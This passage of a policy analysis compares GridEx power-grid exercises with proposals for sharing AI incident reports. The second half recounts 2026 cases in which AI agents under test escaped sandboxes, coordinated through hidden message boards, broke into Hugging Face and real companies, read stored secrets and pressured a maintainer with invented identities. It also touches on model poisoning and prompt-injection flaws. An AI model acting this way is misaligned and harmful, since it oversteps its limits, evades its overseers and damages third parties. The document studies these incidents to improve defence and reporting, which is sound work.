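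Utilities already knew before the exercise that they can't shoot down drones. In December 2025, three months before NERC published the report, Congress had also expanded the powers of state and local police to track and stop threatening drones. The exercise probably made the problem more concrete, because a security manager facing simulated drones over a nuclear plant's switchyard has to decide whom to call. It also gave NERC a new example to show the governments, since only they can change the rules.

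Public reports mostly contain findings that many companies share and that are often addressed to someone else. A lapsed phone subscription would appear only in the company's own notes. Local findings like this may well be the exercise's most useful result, since the company can fix them within a week, but outsiders can't count them.

### Why backup communications keep coming back

Backup communications have been a theme of the reports since GridEx III in 2015. ASIS International describes coordination and emergency communication as regular areas for improvement. These problems could keep recurring because nobody is fixing them, or because each biennial exercise tests these areas harder than the last.

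After GridEx IV in 2017, 22 percent of survey respondents said the exercise had given them no effective chance to practice communicating with outside organizations, according to NERC. After GridEx V in 2019, NERC recommended more coordination with other sectors.

GridEx VI, held in 2021, focused on how power and communications companies depend on each other. Brandon Wales, then the executive director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said communications companies can't operate effectively without power, and power companies need communications to restore it in the right order. Utilities do have satellite phones and mobile radios for when ordinary service fails. According to Utility Dive, Wales said it was unclear what support the government could provide and what companies should handle alone, and he expected to work on this "over the next two years before the next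 GridEx".

Two years later, the GridEx VII tabletop led to another recommendation to look at options for maintaining voice and data links. The Electric Power Research Institute (2025), a research organization funded largely by utilities, said in a slide presentation that there was no nationwide, coordinated technical solution for communicating in a very long and widespread blackout. Many satellite phones rely on ground stations and commercial carriers that would probably be down too. They also lack conference calling and don't connect to the systems that utilities use every day. The institute had proposed its own system, so it had an interest in describing the existing ones as inadequate, but its technical objections are specific enough for a utility to check.

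GridEx's questions about communications have become more precise. In 2017 some players had no real chance to call outsiders, while GridEx VIII asked participants to document each of their four ranked communication channels and find the weak ones. The exercises have taught participants more about the problem, but eight years after the 2017 exercise the country still lacked a shared communications system.

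This is probably because one company can't fix the problem alone. A utility can buy better radios, but they are useful only if neighboring utilities, the gas company and the police have compatible ones. Each organization gains little by buying first, and none is responsible for paying for everyone. Exercises are good at showing that a shared problem exists, but they don't provide a budget or put anyone in charge.

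It would be easier to distinguish learning from repetition if the E-ISAC measured the same thing at every GridEx. It could ask each organization to reach its three most important outside contacts on its third-choice channel, and report the share that succeeded within 15 minutes. An increase from one GridEx to the next would show progress even if the scenario kept getting harder.

The closest thing to such a test came in September 2026, when the US Department of Energy and the E-ISAC invited electricity companies to a month of short communications drills. The department based the drills on lessons from GridEx and its own Clear Path exercises. According to the department's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026), each participant was to contact at least two other organizations over its emergency systems in about 15 minutes, with no scenario to discuss.

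This is a sensible response because it separates the phone call from the rest of GridEx and costs a small utility almost nothing. But participants call at an agreed time, when someone is waiting with a charged handset, so the drill tests the equipment more than readiness for an unexpected call at night. Participants also plan the drills themselves. Unless the department collects and publishes the results, including the failed calls, little more will be known about how well the backups work when GridEx IX starts.

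### Changes that followed the exercises

The Cyber Mutual Assistance Program is the clearest example of the industry working to close a gap. Utilities have long lent each other line crews after storms, and under this program they lend each other cybersecurity specialists. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council set it up after GridEx III, drawing on lessons from exercises and from destructive attacks abroad. Companies practiced using it in GridEx V.

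GridEx is not solely responsible, because a month after GridEx III hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which would have given utility executives a strong reason to act anyway. Practicing a request for help shows only that companies know whom to ask. A borrowed specialist may need days to learn an unfamiliar network, and the attack may be over by then.

After GridEx VII, NERC planned a backup system to take over calls if its hotline for reliability coordinators stopped working. Reliability coordinators, such as PJM, oversee the high-voltage grid across wide areas and can order other companies to act. This is a good recommendation because it concerns a specific piece of equipment, has one owner and can be tested. NERC could consider the problem fixed once it had switched off the main line without warning and every coordinator had still joined the call.

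Other changes are smaller. After one GridEx, ISO New England, which runs the high-voltage grid in six northeastern states, planned to improve its 21-day forecast of energy shortfalls, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx* coverage. The forecast identifies weeks when power plants might run short of fuel, so improving it could help even without an attack.

The E-ISAC has also acted on advice about GridEx itself. More small utilities and Canadian organizations took part in GridEx VIII, and Ball told SecurityWeek (2025) that earlier reports had recommended both changes. The E-ISAC could make them on its own because it controls the registration rules and formats. Recommendations that need several companies and two federal governments to act together have moved much more slowly.

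The E-ISAC does have a process for following up. Sythe, who manages GridEx, is responsible for tracking action items and recommendations, according to Texas RE (2024), the Regional Entity for most of Texas. Four months after the GridEx VII tabletop, the executives met again and agreed on the recommendations, and the E-ISAC began writing an action plan. Manny Cancel, the E-ISAC's chief executive at the time, said several companies had already begun to implement some of the lessons learned.

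He may well have been right, but nobody can tell from "several" and "some" how much of the advice the industry took. A public table listing each recommendation, the organization responsible and the current status would show this. Much of the material should already be in Sythe's files.

### What the GridEx VII survey can show

The E-ISAC could not watch play inside companies during GridEx VII, so it surveyed them afterwards about what had happened. Of the 252 organizations that took part, 82 responded, about a third.

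The E-ISAC extrapolated its figure of 15,000 players, or about 60 per organization, from 70 answers, so the total could depend heavily on who answered. If the E-ISAC simply scaled the answers up, those 70 organizations reported about 4,200 players between them. But organizations that put a lot into the exercise are probably more likely to fill in the form. If the other 182 averaged 30 players each, the true total was under 10,000.

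The same weakness affects what respondents said about how useful the exercise was and how well they performed. A company that lost track of events in the first hour may have been too embarrassed, or too busy fixing things, to answer. People also tend to call something worthwhile after spending two days on it, and the planner who fills in the form may have spent a year.

Some findings are more reliable than this. The median respondent worked with two outside partners, and only 7 percent, or about six organizations, worked with a water utility. If the organizations that answered were more engaged than the rest, they probably also had more partners, so the true figures are likely to be lower. Even if non-respondents had worked with water utilities twice as often as respondents, the overall share would have been only 12 percent.

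That is a gap in a continent-wide rehearsal, because water companies need electricity to run their pumps and many power plants need water for cooling. In a long blackout, water and power companies would have urgent questions for each other. No state energy office registered either. These offices help governors plan for energy shortages, and in a real emergency they would be asking utilities for information while the utilities were trying to restore power.

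The survey is more trustworthy as evidence of GridEx's weaknesses than of its achievements, because bad news about the exercise doesn't flatter the people who report it. The same reasoning applies to the complaints of the 22 percent who were unhappy with communications in 2017.

### Exercises and real emergencies

GridEx's organizers say it has helped in real events. According to RTO Insider, NERC and federal officials said after GridEx VI that the exercise had helped the industry prepare for the security threats it then faced. An article on README, a site run by the security firm Synack, makes a stronger claim in its title, *Dire grid hacking scenario sparked "shields up" approach to Russian threat*. "Shields Up" was the US government's campaign in early 2022 urging companies to strengthen their defenses as Russia invaded Ukraine.

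The timing makes some influence plausible. About 200 senior leaders from utilities and the US and Canadian governments discussed the GridEx VI scenario in November 2021, three months before the invasion, so they knew one another and had recently thought about an attack on the grid. But the government addressed the campaign to every industry, and a war involving a country known for hacking power grids was reason enough on its own to raise defenses. No attack cut off power in North America at the time, so the response to one was never tested.

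Storms are a harsher test, and the Texas blackouts of February 2021 were discouraging. As power plants failed in extreme cold, the grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Some of the cuts hit gas wells and processing plants that supplied the power plants, leaving the power plants with even less fuel. FERC and NERC found that most of the gas facilities they examined had not been identified as sites to spare from the cuts.

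GridEx V had taken place 15 months earlier, and NERC had then recommended more coordination across sectors. The storm exposed the kind of gap the recommendation was about, and the people who would have had to close it worked in different industries under different regulators. This doesn't prove that the exercise failed, since the advice was general and gas companies had no duty to follow it.

Health services have a larger research literature on exercises. In *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017), Skryabina and colleagues reviewed published studies and found that exercises generally improved participants' knowledge and confidence and revealed weaknesses in plans. Much of that evidence came from asking participants soon after the exercise, as the E-ISAC does after GridEx. Confidence can help in an emergency, since people who doubt the plan may not follow it,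 but an overconfident team can be slow to notice that the plan isn't working.

Skryabina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed health workers who had treated victims of the May 2017 Manchester Arena bombing in England, which killed 22 people. Those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared. This is closer to the evidence needed for GridEx because it comes from a real response, although workers who attend exercises may already be more experienced or more interested in emergencies.

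Other parts of the Manchester response went badly. A year earlier, in an exercise simulating a terrorist attack on a shopping center, communication had broken down between the police control room and the other emergency services. On the night of the bombing, the police duty officer was overwhelmed with calls and did not tell those services that he had declared a terrorist attack. Firefighters reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion. The public inquiry concluded that the police had failed to learn from earlier exercises.

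The Manchester exercise exposed a weakness and the police knew about it, but the same thing still went wrong in the real emergency. Utilities should therefore worry that GridEx reports raise backup communications again every two years.

A fair test of GridEx would compare utilities that took part with others that did not, after the same storm. Researchers could look at how quickly each one called neighboring utilities, reported to the government and restored power. The utilities would have to be of similar size, since large ones are more likely to take part and can better afford repair crews. Researchers would also need to know which format each participant had played, which the E-ISAC's registration records might show.

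### Who writes the test, and who acts on the result

Utilities customize the GridEx scenario, so a company that has never tried to run the grid from its backup control center can write a script in which the main one stays open. The company isn't necessarily avoiding a hard test on purpose, because planners tend to pick attacks they know how to describe, and those are usually the ones the company has already thought about.

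The E-ISAC can fairly reply that it doesn't know each company's weak points, and that the common scenario limits how far any company can avoid trouble. The planners have also included real dangers in the scenarios over the years, such as ransomware, compromised suppliers, and rifle fire at high-voltage substations, according to Security Magazine. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some for four days.

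A modest improvement would be to have a neighboring utility write one inject that the company's own planner doesn't see. A more expensive one would be to run more full-scale exercises, which outsiders can watch. The Idaho National Laboratory has helped run such exercises. In *Does practice make perfect* (2024), a talk at an industrial security conference, its staff discussed where utilities had responded well and where they needed to prepare better.

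Nuclear plants face much stricter tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each plant to hold an emergency exercise every two years, which its inspectors observe. It also tracks how often staff correctly classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend measures to protect the public, all within set times. A plant that gets fewer than 90 percent right over two years can expect extra inspections.

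Unlike GridEx, this gives the commission a measure of performance that doesn't rely on the players' own opinions. But grading gives plants a reason to practice for the grade. In 2011 the commission required more varied scenarios because exercises had become predictable enough that staff could learn to expect a particular sequence of events.

If NERC graded GridEx, utilities would probably write easier scripts and send their best shift, and they might stop describing their mistakes. The separation rule exists because of a similar worry about reports. Having no pass mark is therefore reasonable for an exercise meant to overwhelm its players. The lack of any visible consequence for ignoring its recommendations is harder to defend.

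The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, puts pressure on airlines and regulators without penalties. It can't order them to do anything, but it publishes its recommendations, tracks the replies and gives each recommendation a status such as "Open—Unacceptable Response". The Department of Transportation must answer any recommendation addressed to it within 90 days. An agency can refuse, but only in writing, and reporters can find the letter if there is another crash.

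NERC could do the same for recommendations to governments, industry groups and itself, since these don't reveal weaknesses at particular utilities. For advice to individual companies, it could publish totals, such as the share of companies that had tested a backup channel since the last exercise. Some entries would have to stay on the members' portal, because a detailed public list of open weaknesses would help attackers. NERC could start with the drone guidance and the hotline failover, which are already public.

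## What AI companies would have to share

Warnings and exercises depend on knowing what can go wrong, and in 2026 AI companies learned a good deal about that, mostly by accident. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank measures for AI security. They ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI models, and a mistake in Irregular's test environment led to several of the year's incidents.

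AI incident intelligence covers failures and attacks that involve an AI model or a company that makes or uses one. The E-ISAC already handles some types of this intelligence, or similar types.

### Four kinds of incident intelligence

Some of this intelligence concerns attacks on AI companies. In February 2026 Google announced that "commercially motivated" actors had tried to copy its Gemini model in a distillation attack, sending more than 100,000 prompts in one session, according to Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026). A developer could share account names, network addresses and methods, much as a utility does after a break-in. But someone copying a model can look like a customer who uses it heavily, so the most useful indicator may be a pattern of prompts.

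Developers also learn about crimes that people commit with their models. Attackers are moving from experiments to using AI on an industrial scale, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In a later report, Google described an espionage group, allegedly linked to China, that used Gemini to design a system for automating the early stages of a break-in. The group tried to build the system but did not succeed, and Google disabled the assets involved, SiliconANGLE reported.

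The E-ISAC circulates similar information, such as the aliases of North Korean job applicants, but it usually gets it from the organizations targeted. An AI developer may see an attacker preparing before anyone has been targeted. If Google closes a group's accounts, the group can open new ones with another developer, so Google's rivals would need the warning first.

Reports of software flaws in AI products would be the closest match to what the E-ISAC shares. Researchers at the security firm Tenable found weaknesses that could have let attackers trick Gemini into helping them steal data, and Google patched them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*. Google can fix a product that runs on its own computers for everyone at once, whereas each utility has to update its own controllers. Organizations that run their own copy of a model,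 or have built tools around one, would still need a warning.

Harmful behavior by the AI system itself has no real counterpart at the E-ISAC. A substation controller can fail, but it doesn't look for another way to finish its job when someone blocks the first one, the way an AI agent sometimes does even when nobody is attacking it.

Warnings about AI agents are harder to write than the E-ISAC's warnings, which can tell members which file to search for and which update to install. An agent's misbehavior may have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy", as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The misbehavior also varies between runs, so a second company might give the same model the same task and see nothing wrong. Krell still supports SAFE, a proposed exchange for AI incident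 reports, because he thinks near misses would be its most valuable material and companies now seldom publish them.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best test of Krell's objection is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models ran without some of the safeguards in its public products, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

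| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note for other agents on a shared software server. Others soon did the same. | Apparently nothing |
| By May 26 | Agents got around limits on internet access. | An internal team saw the messages and some of the forbidden access. |
| June 26–27 | Agents took control of the server. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a test and let the test continue. |
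| July 4–5 | The agents' heavy activity put the server out of action. | Staff discovered the takeover and shut the server down. |
| July 6–7 | — | OpenAI reported a flaw to the server software's supplier, JFrog, and resumed testing. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. | Apparently nothing |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to their test. | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without naming OpenAI. |
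| July 19–20 | Agents got deep into OpenAI's own systems. | An alert led OpenAI's staff to the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed it on July 21. |

According to the Center for AI Safety, some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were going beyond the test but continued. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13. He was one of three outside investigators who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the period they covered, so the account of the signs it missed in May and June comes from OpenAI.

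### When a warning could have gone out

OpenAI's staff had seen enough by late May to send a first confidential warning. They could have written that agents whose tasks were blocked were leaving messages for one another on a shared server and reaching the internet, and asked whether anyone else had seen this. Other developers and outside evaluators could then have searched their own servers for files that no person had put there.

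On June 27 the on-call staff could have added that the agents were exploring the network. This is the sort of half-understood event that the E-ISAC asks utilities to phone in. But OpenAI had not yet shared the information internally. As late as July 6, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI later said that agents' behavior doesn't always fit neatly into its safety or security categories. A company probably needs one place where staff can report odd behavior before it can report to a sharing center.

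OpenAI sent one warning in time, to JFrog on July 6. This part of the breach resembled ordinary cybersecurity, and JFrog's release notes later listed eight software flaws, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the case. But two days after the warning, the agents got out again through a different, previously unknown flaw. A warning about the agents' behavior would still have been useful after the first flaw was gone.

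A warning on July 6, five days before the attack, could also have helped Hugging Face. In May, agents had used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online. If OpenAI had searched its logs and told Hugging Face what it found, Hugging Face could have canceled those credentials, looked for others and watched for unusual activity. It might not have done all this in five days. The surest way to prevent the breach was for OpenAI to keep its tests switched off.

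The strongest case for sharing comes from the days after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation found traces of an OpenAI server. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. If Hugging Face already had those traces and had circulated them, OpenAI could have recognized its own server. The companies made the connection on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that on July 19 agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. A routine exchange of indicators like the E-ISAC's might have prevented that.

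Krell is therefore only partly right. Nobody can patch a model's behavior overnight, but other companies could check for the conditions this behavior depended on. OpenAI had accidentally given agents tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. It had let many agents write to the same server, and its training had sometimes rewarded them for using forbidden methods. A developer that learned this could remove impossible tasks from its own tests and check what its training rewards.

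One company's report would also be more informative to other companies if copies of a model tend to misbehave alike in the same situation. Anderson considers this a danger in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, but the breach doesn't establish how often this happens.

### The incidents that came to light afterwards

OpenAI's public disclosure worked as a warning, but it came late. Two days later, on July 23, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious, a Claude model broke into a real company and reached a database of the company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

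Anthropic notified Irregular, which had built the tests, and the three affected organizations on July 27, and published its account three days later. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic has since counted a fourth incident, also in a test by Irregular.

On August 5 Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organization's systems during a test by Irregular, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The day before, OpenAI had reported a separate incident in an Irregular test, ComplexDiscovery noted. In September Google confirmed a press report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test. Google said Gemini had stopped in each case before doing further damage. Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked, according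 to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Irregular had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, so one supplier's error exposed four rival developers. Better monitoring would have helped more than a sharing center, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the first Anthropic incident, in April, until July. If they had noticed it and shared a warning promptly, Irregular might have closed the connection before Gemini used it in May.

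Google may have been in a better position to warn others, depending on when its staff learned what Gemini had done. If they knew in May, a confidential message to Irregular could have protected Irregular's other customers for two months. But if they found out only when Irregular told the affected developers in late July, Google had nothing to share before then.

Once Anthropic knew, Irregular told all the affected developers within days, by its own account. But a supplier warns only its customers, and it chooses the wording. Irregular's later review blamed "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. In both Anthropic's and Google's cases, part of the trouble was that a fictional target shared its name with a real company. Other evaluators could make the same mistake, and a sharing center could warn all of them.

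The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. The agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, TechLetters reported. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who declined the code. *What Frontier Agents Do When the Guardrails Come Off* reports that the institute noticed unusual traffic on July 28, contained it within about an hour and found that it had caused no harm.

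Agents in the institute's tests also left public instructions that later agents followed. Two months earlier, OpenAI's staff had seen agents leaving one another messages, but OpenAI did not explain this publicly until August 5. A confidential warning before then might have led the institute to look for such messages sooner.

Outsiders may also be the first to notice an incident. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. A center that took reports only from AI companies could miss a case like this.

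### How many reports, and what counts as one

By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, Free Press Journal reported, citing Axios. Most are not known to have caused harm. Developers run so many tests that even a low failure rate produces a large total. In tests that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 could complete only by escaping its environment, it tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 attempts.

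The E-ISAC received three mandatory cyber reports in 2024. An AI center would instead receive too many reports if members sent it everything, so members would have to filter them first. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this pass flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Because Claude is Anthropic's own model, outsiders would want to check a sample.

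Members could send a separate report whenever an agent reached someone else's systems, took over a system it was meant only to use, or tried to deceive a real person. They could report everything else as totals, with the number of runs, and describe any new pattern once. The threshold for a separate report should not depend on harm or on whether the model is on sale. Nearly all of the summer's incidents happened in testing, and California officials said even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

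Totals are useful only if companies count the same thing. Anthropic's first three incidents comprised six runs, four of which hit the same company. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one test scenario. Anthropic, however, had described three different scenarios. The UK institute counted both runs and actions. Companies should probably report runs, affected organizations and underlying causes separately.

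Public databases can't easily clear up the confusion later. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an international incident monitor that lists Meta's breach twice, with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions unauthorized changes to systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred.

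Test conditions also affect the measured rates. OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise its test infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. A rate from a test without safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how the public product behaves.

### Reports that teach misuse

A detailed account of how an agent got out of a test could help a criminal do the same on purpose. After Google's analysts found criminals using AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw, their chief analyst, John Hultquist, said there were "good reasons" to withhold details, according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. Agents might also use such accounts. OpenAI's agents searched the internet for anything that would help them pass their tests, and developers train new models on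 public text.

Other companies need to know the conditions in which an attack happened, the signs it left and what to check, but they rarely need the steps. Sharing more about a software flaw becomes safer once the supplier has released a fix, but a model's behavior has no equivalent date. The detailed steps should therefore go only to the few people who can use them for defense, such as the developer's engineers and the owner of the affected system.

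Secrecy also makes it easy to hide embarrassing facts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigators' full report, says at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A sharing center could ask for a similar statement with each report.

### A minimal report

METR, which evaluates AI models, has listed what investigators of an agent's misbehavior should establish, including which models were involved, the conditions and safeguards in place, and whether the agent tried to deceive anyone. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner. A first report to a sharing center should cover even less than the narrower investigation.

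The table shows a possible set of fields, filled in with facts Anthropic published on July 30 about its most serious incident. The marking and the suggested checks are not from Anthropic.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|
| Marking | AMBER until Irregular corrects its environment, then GREEN |
| Status and dates | An incident. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and identified this case by July 24. |
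| Model and setting | Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs of a cybersecurity test built by an outside partner |
| Task and limits | Find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that there was no internet access but set no limits on where to look. |
| What happened | The environment was online, and the fictional company shared its name with a real one. The model broke into the real company's systems and continued after its reasoning identified them as real. |
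| Safeguards | The model had its usual safety training. The misuse filters and monitoring of the public product were off. |
| Effect on others | The model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of real data. |
| Who knows | Anthropic sent notices to Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. |
| Shared components | Irregular's test environment, which other developers also use |
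| What others should check | Whether a test environment can reach the internet, whether its fictional names match real companies, and whether old transcripts contain public web addresses |
| Withheld or unknown | The company's name and the steps of the break-in are withheld. How often other models would do the same is unknown. |

On July 24 Anthropic could have filled in the fields for shared components and suggested checks and left several others blank. Irregular's other customers could then have started checking three days before Irregular heard from Anthropic.

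Anonymity would be harder to preserve for AI developers than for utilities. When the E-ISAC warns about a controller, it can name the manufacturer without naming the utility that reported the problem, but an AI developer reporting on its own model is both the manufacturer and the reporter. In this incident, the developer could have left out the model's name because the main error was in the test environment and the checks apply to any model. If the main problem were the model's own behavior, deployers would need the model's name, which would identify the developer.

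## Who would run AI incident sharing, and who would see the reports

So few companies train the leading AI models that a developer can't count on staying anonymous when it submits a candid report. It will want to know who runs the center, who else can read the report, and how those readers could act on it. By December 2026, several organizations had proposed to run AI incident sharing, but most of their plans had not yet been carried out. California, New York and the European Union had passed laws requiring developers to report some incidents.

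### The government's AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, called for an AI-ISAC. The plan assigned the job of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI-ISAC would share information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

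In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said a draft memo on an AI information-sharing center was circulating within the government, with several options open and no launch date. His top priority was finding the right balance between government and industry leadership, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, and he wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. The government had apparently still not launched the center by early December.

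Andersen's agency, part of Homeland Security, is the obvious one to build the center, but its role in AI has become unclear. An August report urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and put the agency in charge of it (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The White House then set up an AI task force, but in November Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was missing from public discussion of it. Experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

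A private organization already uses the name AI-ISAC. The International Association of Certified ISAOs, whose members exchange threat information without having to belong to one industry, launched it in October 2025 at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) describes a platform for government, industry and researchers. The announcement names two former Homeland Security officials as speakers at the launch webinar, but no AI developer as a member.

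The ISAC for information technology companies, IT-ISAC, sees no need for a new center. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing and malware have no ISACs of their own. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums, and the existing ISACs exchange information through a national council. The government can already send these ISACs any intelligence it has about AI threats.

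The IT-ISAC makes a good case for using existing ISACs to share reports about attackers who use AI, since this would save the cost of a new staff and the years it takes members to trust one. But all of its examples are methods that human attackers use, and it doesn't discuss AI agents that attack a company without anyone telling them to. An existing ISAC could add a group for those incidents, though it would need analysts who understand how developers train and test models. The IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new center would compete with it for members' time.

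Another objection is that the Action Plan's description of the center mentions infrastructure sectors but not the companies that train the models, although Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to use it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want the exchange to be between frontier developers and national security agencies. They mainly worry that someone will secretly tamper with a model during training so that it behaves normally until it meets a trigger.

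In one experiment, Anthropic researchers used just 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Developers train on much of the same public text, so one set of poisoned web pages could affect models from several developers. The first developer to find the pages could give the others their addresses without revealing much about its own training. An intelligence agency might know who had planted the pages.

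*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a fusion center, where government and company staff would work on threat information together. Hersman's main concern is the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Attempts are rare, and much of what the government knows about them is classified, so companies can't learn it from one another. An ordinary ISAC would be of limited help because the companies would have little information to share.

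Hersman also describes an episode that might make developers hesitate to join. On June 12, 2026, the government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 model and a safeguarded version, Fable 5, because of a safeguard bypass that the company called narrow. Anthropic restored access on June 30. Hersman sees the episode as a reason to build regular channels, because officials and the company were improvising without an agreed set of facts. A developer could also conclude that reporting a weakness to the government may cost it weeks of sales.

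### What the companies have set up

The Frontier Model Forum already gives leading developers a way to share information in confidence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Members must develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, according to Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI*. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about flaws in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

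The four developers whose models got out of Irregular's tests in 2026 had all signed the agreement. Even so, Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, so the Forum evidently hadn't given it enough warning to start sooner. That may not be the Forum's fault, since OpenAI's own leaders did not understand the early signs until July. But the Forum's membership is also too narrow for incidents like these, because it doesn't include Irregular or Hugging Face, which could have done the most with a warning.

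The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would admit many more organizations. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other companies drafted the proposal for the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*. The alliance has since moved under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects (THE Journal, *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation*, 2026). In early September the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and the exchange had apparently not begun taking reports by December.

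Under the draft, members would agree to report an AI system that accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives this list and says AI developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, researchers and infrastructure operators could take part. The draft also invites confidential reports of near misses.

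According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security limits. Listed US companies also have four business days to tell investors about material cyber incidents, so the exchange might learn of some incidents no earlier than investors do.

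The four-day limit would have done little in Anthropic's case. Anthropic had identified three of its incidents by Friday, July 24. If the limit had started running then, it would have expired on Thursday, July 30, the day Anthropic told the public. The reporting rules would have worked even less well for OpenAI, whose agents took over one of its own servers in late June. None of the three kinds of reportable event clearly covers that, so SAFE would have heard about it only if the staff who had let the test continue had volunteered it as a near miss.

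The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to the reporting system that NASA runs for aviation, according to Digital Magazin's *SAFE Working Group*. Both are voluntary and confidential. But SAFE's organizers can't match the FAA's promises to pilots about enforcement and immunity, because only a government can limit its own enforcement powers. They say SAFE would work within members' existing legal obligations, Infosecurity Magazine reported, so a member would still have to answer a subpoena.

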